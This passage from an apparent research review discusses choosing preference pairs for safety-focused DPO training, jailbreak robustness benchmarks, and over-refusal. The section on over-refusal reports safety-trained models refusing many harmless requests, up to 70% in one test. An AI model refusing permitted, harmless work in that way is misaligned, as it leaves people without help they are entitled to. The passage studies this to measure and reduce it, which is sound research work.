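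Variety may matter most when the training data would otherwise lack something the test requires. In the DOG-DPO pool, jailbreak examples could well be what is lacking. A random sample of 30,000 pairs would include only about 740 from Egida, while a method that favors unusual directions could include several thousand. Since 2,000 Egida pairs were enough to produce most of the improvement in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' models, a larger share of Egida could account for much of DOG-DPO's advantage over random selection.

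Some of that advantage may also come from overlap between the training and test requests. Egida draws 520 of its requests from AdvBench and 307 from HarmBench, and Zhang and colleagues tested their models on requests from both, though with different attacks. Repeating the experiment without Egida, and comparing DOG-DPO with a random sample that takes the same number of pairs from each dataset, would show whether choosing by geometry helps beyond producing a better mix of datasets.

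The quality and order of the pairs can also matter. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,406 filtered, contrasting pairs worked better than training on the larger set they came from. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models in stages of increasing difficulty, using a random 75% of the pairs from each stage. This matched or beat ordinary DPO on all the pairs. Because the subset was random, the order of training must have made the difference.

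### When a safer model refuses too much

A model that refuses every request also has a low attack success rate (ASR), so a selection method may appear to improve robustness only because it picks more pairs that reward refusals. Over-refusal tests check for this with harmless prompts such as "How do I kill a computer process?"

DOG-DPO's extra robustness did not come with more refusals of safe prompts than random selection produced. On 250 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B refused 12.8% before DPO, 15.7% after DOG-DPO and 16.0% after training on random pairs. For Gemma, the corresponding rates were 21.8%, 22.3% and 24.4%. DPO itself may have made both models slightly more cautious.

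Selective DPO, which drops pairs that are too difficult for the model, shows why it is necessary to check for over-refusal. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced the attack success rate to zero on AutoDAN, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, better than DOG-DPO on two of the three. But the model also refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Goodfire's changes to the OLMo 2 data raised over-refusal only slightly, both with filtering and with label swapping.

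Adding more safety data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' experiments, the rate of these refusals stayed fairly stable in three models, but with about 4,000 pairs it rose above 20% in Llama-3.1-70B, which was also the safest of the four. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of the harmless requests in one test and 70% in a harder one, while Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even with 100,000. They counted refusals by keyword, which can mistake a polite opening for a refusal, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

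Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing ordinary preference data with safety pairs, because every proportion they tried left the models less safe than training on safety pairs alone. But ordinary preference pairs rarely contrast an answer with an unnecessary refusal, whereas some of NVIDIA's safety pairs do. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes more than 9,000 pairs with that contrast in its training data, all using responses from the model being trained. A method like DOG-DPO could miss the benefit of such pairs if its pool contained only harmful prompts, because no selection from that pool can teach the model when to answer.
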